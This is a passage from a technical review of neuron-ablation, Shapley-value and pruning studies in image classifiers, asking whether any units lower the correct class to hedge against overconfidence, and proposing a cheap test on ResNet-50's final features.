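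The test set contains 892 fives, so the gain is 51 digits, against a loss of about 2,590 among the other digits. Unit 3 therefore clearly did much more good than harm. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training made the network misclassify a small number of digits in order to get many more right, but a damaged network that answered "five" more often would produce the same pattern. The network also had no bias terms, so some of its units may have acted as thresholds, like the red-blue channel in the green-pixel network.

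They also removed units in pairs. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised the share of fives the network recognised by 5.16 percentage points, while removing them separately raised it by only 3.14 and 0.45 points. Two units can therefore reduce recognition of a class by more than the sum of their separate effects, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each suppress a third. But the excess here is only 14 digits, which is easy to find when searching through 190 possible pairs and ten classes.

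In the same paper, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, taking out 1% to 25% of a layer at a time. The network got worse at recognizing most classes but better at recognizing some, especially when the groups were small and came from layers that mattered little to its overall performance.

Chance alone could produce this result, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If a removal corrected the predictions for a random 2% of all images and spoiled them for another random 3%, accuracy would still rise in about a quarter of the 1,000 classes. Gains like these are not evidence of anything until they also appear on a second set of images. The same applies to the small gains in AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues dismissed as not meaningful.

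Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, guarded against this problem. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they used the training images to rank the units by how much removing each one hurt performance. They then removed sets of units and measured the effect on validation images.

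For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the 492 least important units reduced it only to 77.7%. Bau and colleagues also report that removing the least important units can improve accuracy on a single class. They ranked the units and tested the effect of removing them on different images, so selection bias does not explain the improvement.

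Their measure of accuracy might explain this result, however. It gives ski resorts as much weight as the other 364 places combined, although they make up only one in 365 images in a balanced dataset. Suppose the network labels 63% of ski resorts correctly and wrongly gives that label to 0.2% of other places. Its balanced accuracy is then 81.4%. If removing some units makes the network use the label more often, and the figures become 73% and 2%, balanced accuracy rises to 85.5%. But there are 36,400 other pictures for every 100 ski resorts, so the network gets 10 more ski resorts right and mislabels 655 more of the other pictures. Units that correctly suppress a rare label would therefore look harmful by this measure.

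Bau and colleagues also found that the units most important to a class mostly fire more when that class is likely. This fits the usual view that units are detectors that support a class. It provides little evidence about units that oppose a class, because ranking units by how much their removal hurts accuracy puts opposing units at the bottom.

Research on audio suggests another reason why removing units can help other classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, a 2026 paper, reports that an audio model recognised country and pop better after the removal of 26 neurons that respond specifically to classical music and jazz. The paper attributes the improvement to the model having relied too much on those neurons. They look like detectors for rival classes. If some pop songs activate the jazz neurons, removing those neurons takes away false evidence against "pop".

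### Filters with negative Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 depends on a few filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou then looked for filters that matter to one class, leaving out the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" cut accuracy on carousels to 20%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. When they chose the filters by neuron conductance, a method based on slopes, accuracy fell to 64% and 40%. They calculated the values on 25 carousel photographs and tested the removals on another 25, so 8% accuracy means two photographs classified correctly. All these filters raise the correct class. The paper reports no matching experiment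 on the filters with the most negative values for an ImageNet class.

Ghorbani and Zou found that a face classifier became more accurate when some of its filters were removed. They trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to classify faces as male or female from celebrity photographs. It was 98% accurate on similar photographs but much less accurate on PPB, a set of faces chosen to represent black and white women and men equally. They used half of PPB to find the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy, then tested the network without those filters on the other half. Average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

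These filters lowered the correct class on many held-out images, and the effect is too large to be noise. But on these faces they caused errors rather than preventing them. If the four groups are equally large, the gain of 27.2 points for black women accounts for the whole rise of 6.8 points in the average. Accuracy also rose substantially for white women, so it must have fallen for men. Removing the filters apparently made the network answer "female" more often. Adjusting the constant for the "female" class might have achieved much of the same improvement, but Ghorbani and Zou did not compare the two methods.

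Ghorbani and Zou also found filters that lower the correct class only under attack. An adversary made tiny changes to ImageNet pictures so that Inception-v3 would misclassify them as a randomly chosen class, and succeeded nearly every time. The researchers scored each filter highly if it helped the adversary or reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. After they removed the 16 filters with the highest scores, the attack succeeded on 0.1% of pictures, and the network correctly classified many of the altered pictures.

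Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74% to 67%, so as a group these filters supported the correct class on ordinary photographs. The same filters can therefore raise the correct class's score on ordinary images and lower it on images that an adversary designed to exploit them. In the second case the filters helped produce wrong answers, which is almost the opposite of hedging against overconfidence.

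Dropout makes such filters harder to find one at a time. When Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters, the Shapley values moved closer to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout greatly reduced the damage that removing one unit could do to any single class. In networks trained this way, a search for inhibition neurons would have to rely more on removing groups of units.

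### A network in which every neuron pushes the same way

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Stefan and Marius analysed a convolutional network that Stephen Casper had set as a puzzle. The network was trained to sort MNIST digits into two classes, and solvers had to work out the rule behind the labels. Class 1 contained images that closely resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with black and white swapped. Class 0 contained everything in between.

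Stefan and Marius describe 48 of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer as detecting the 1, 31 as detecting its negative and 121 as dead. Every neuron with a significant effect raised class 1 relative to class 0 when it fired. They call this atypical, because one would usually expect some neurons to support each class, and suggest that the network treated class 0 as the default.

To test this account, researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should affect it in the same way. About 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Removing the detectors of the negative reduced accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative but hardly changed it on images resembling the 1.

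A trained classifier therefore does not need an opposing unit for every class. On images of class 1, none of the significant neurons opposed the correct class. To be less confident about some of these images, the network could only make its detectors fire less or give them smaller weights. But lower confidence had little benefit in this puzzle, since a fixed rule determined every label and only images near the boundary were hard to classify. Stefan and Marius measured accuracy and logits, so their results do not show whether the network was overconfident.

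Whether the same neurons lower class 0 depends on the value their activations are compared with. With only two classes, a neuron that supports class 1 counts against class 0. Stefan and Marius first set the detectors to zero, but this pushed almost every image into class 1 because the detectors of the negative normally rested below zero. They then used each neuron's lowest activation in the dataset. On a typical image of class 0, a detector resting just above its minimum raises the correct class when compared with zero and slightly lowers it when compared with the minimum. A search for inhibition neurons could therefore count all 31 of these detectors or none of them.

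### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how hidden neurons raise and lower a classifier's output. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels that strongly raised the highest logit in some parts of an image tended to lower it in others. Across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this relationship weakened steadily with depth, and channels in later layers tended to contribute mainly in one direction.

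Some late channels therefore mostly lower the leading logit, which on most images belongs to the correct class. ResNet-50 would show this pattern if it had inhibition neurons, but also if it had only detectors of rival classes. A channel that lowered every logit equally would also produce the pattern, without changing any probability. Melander and colleagues also tried a contrastive target, which would cancel such an equal shift if it subtracts the logits of rival classes, but they used it to check how sparse the contributions were, not how many were negative.

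The method used by Melander and colleagues can also measure a neuron's contribution to the entropy of the output, which is more directly related to confidence. A channel that contributes positively to entropy spreads out the probabilities. Melander and colleagues found that contributions to entropy, like those to the top logit, were concentrated in a few parts of the image, and then used the top logit for their main analyses. One could test for hedging by separating the images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong, and checking whether channels raise the entropy mostly on confident errors.

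The rest of the paper uses only the positive contributions, grouped into "modes", which are sets of channels that tend to act together. Removing the top 2% of channels in the two modes most closely tied to "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others.

Other methods also hide negative effects or leave them out. Hesse and colleagues, who study encoded absences, point out that many explanation methods keep the size of each contribution but discard its sign. *SALVE* (2025) calculates how far one must weaken a feature to suppress a confident prediction, and excludes images on which the feature does not raise the logit of that class. These choices make sense for finding what supports a class, but they mean that the methods best suited to finding inhibition neurons have mostly not been used to look for them.

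The closest result to a positive finding comes from a supplementary experiment by Melander and colleagues on ViT-B, a Vision Transformer. They grouped its hidden dimensions by activation instead of contribution, chose the group most correlated with a class, and removed increasingly large shares of it. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt performance on that class less than on another class chosen at random. They suggest that the network represents some classes in hidden units that oppose those classes, perhaps to keep signals within a certain range.

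The experiment by Melander and colleagues does not show that the units oppose the target class. If removing the units cut accuracy from 80% to 60% on the target class and from 80% to 50% on another class, they would matter less to the target class but still support it. Removing strongly active dimensions also changes the number that layer normalisation divides by, which alters every logit. To show opposition, the experiment would have to find that removing the units raises a class's log-odds on pictures of that class. For each layer, it used six trials of ten target classes, with ten images per class.

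### Pruning and calibration

Pruning removes weights, filters or channels to make a network smaller. If a network relies on many hedging neurons and pruning removes them, the smaller network should be more overconfident.

Evidence from standard classifiers goes slightly against the idea that they learn inhibition neurons to avoid overconfidence. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) compares several VGG and ResNet networks before and after pruning. Removing individual weights lowered the calibration error at every pruning level tested. Removing up to 40% or 50% of the filters or channels, depending on the network, left the calibration error similar or lower, and removing more did not raise it much.

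However, pruning methods are designed to keep the most important parts of a network, so they may have kept the hedging neurons. Entropy neurons in GPT-2, for example, have unusually large weights, so a method that removes small weights would spare them. Pruning may also have removed both neurons that raise confidence and neurons that lower it, with effects that roughly cancelled out.

*Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) found a clearer change in confidence in a network that predicts collisions from video. Switching off units in the feed-forward layers made the network's scores less extreme well before it worsened their ranking. Together, the removed units had therefore been making the scores more extreme, which is the opposite of hedging. Refitting the slope and offset of the scores on validation data reduced the ECE from 23.6%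 to 6.4%. This corrects a change in overall scale, but a lower ECE can hide errors on particular inputs, as in the earlier example with clear and ambiguous images.

Two other papers attribute overconfidence to the most influential units. *Calibrate and Prune* (2020) hypothesizes that the neurons with the largest magnitude are the most useful to keep when shrinking a network, but also carry the highest risk of overconfidence. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) removes neurons from the final features of a ResNet-50 if their influence on the outputs is close to zero or far above average. The aim is to stop the network from being confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes.

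Both papers propose roughly the reverse of the inhibition hypothesis, that influential neurons cause overconfidence. But the 2024 method averages the size of each neuron's influence over all the classes, without regard to direction. If a final feature strongly lowered the leading class on ambiguous pictures, the method could remove it along with neurons that strongly raised the leading class. In GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with large weights that reduce confidence, so the size of a neuron's weights does not show whether it raises or lowers confidence.

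Nobody seems to have published a search for entropy neurons in a Vision Transformer. The first step would be easy to repeat on the model's last block, because Stolfo and colleagues picked their candidates from the weights alone. One could then run the ablations described earlier.

### The missing measurement

The table shows what the main studies measured when they removed units or calculated their effects.

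| Study | Network | Effect on a class | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyes and colleagues | small MNIST network, VGG-19 | accuracy on each class | not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet-18 | accuracy on each class | not measured |
| Bau and colleagues | VGG-16 | balanced accuracy on each class | not measured |
| Ghorbani and Zou | Inception-v3, SqueezeNet | accuracy on each class or group | not measured |
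| Stefan and Marius | small MNIST network | difference between the two logits | not measured |
| Melander and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT-B | contribution to the highest logit | not measured |
| *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* | VGG, ResNet | not separated by unit | ECE after removing many units |

None of these studies appears to have measured how removing one unit, or one correlated group, changes the loss on confident errors. The studies of single units or small groups did not measure calibration, and the studies of calibration removed many units at once. There is good evidence that some filters lower the correct class on some held-out images, most clearly from the SqueezeNet experiment, but no direct evidence that any unit prevents overconfidence by doing so.

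The final features could be tested with little computation, so computing demands don't explain the gap there. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, and a single linear layer maps them to the logits. One could run the network once on the 50,000 validation images, store the features, and then recompute the probabilities with each feature replaced in turn. That takes about 100 million softmax calculations over 1,000 classes, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. The results would show how replacing each feature changes the correct class's log-odds, the loss on right answers and on confident errors, and calibration. A feature that lowered the correct class's log-odds, and whose removal raised the average loss mainly through confident errors, would be the first serious candidate for a hedging neuron in an image classifier. It would then have to pass the tests for correlated partners and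 rival-class detection.
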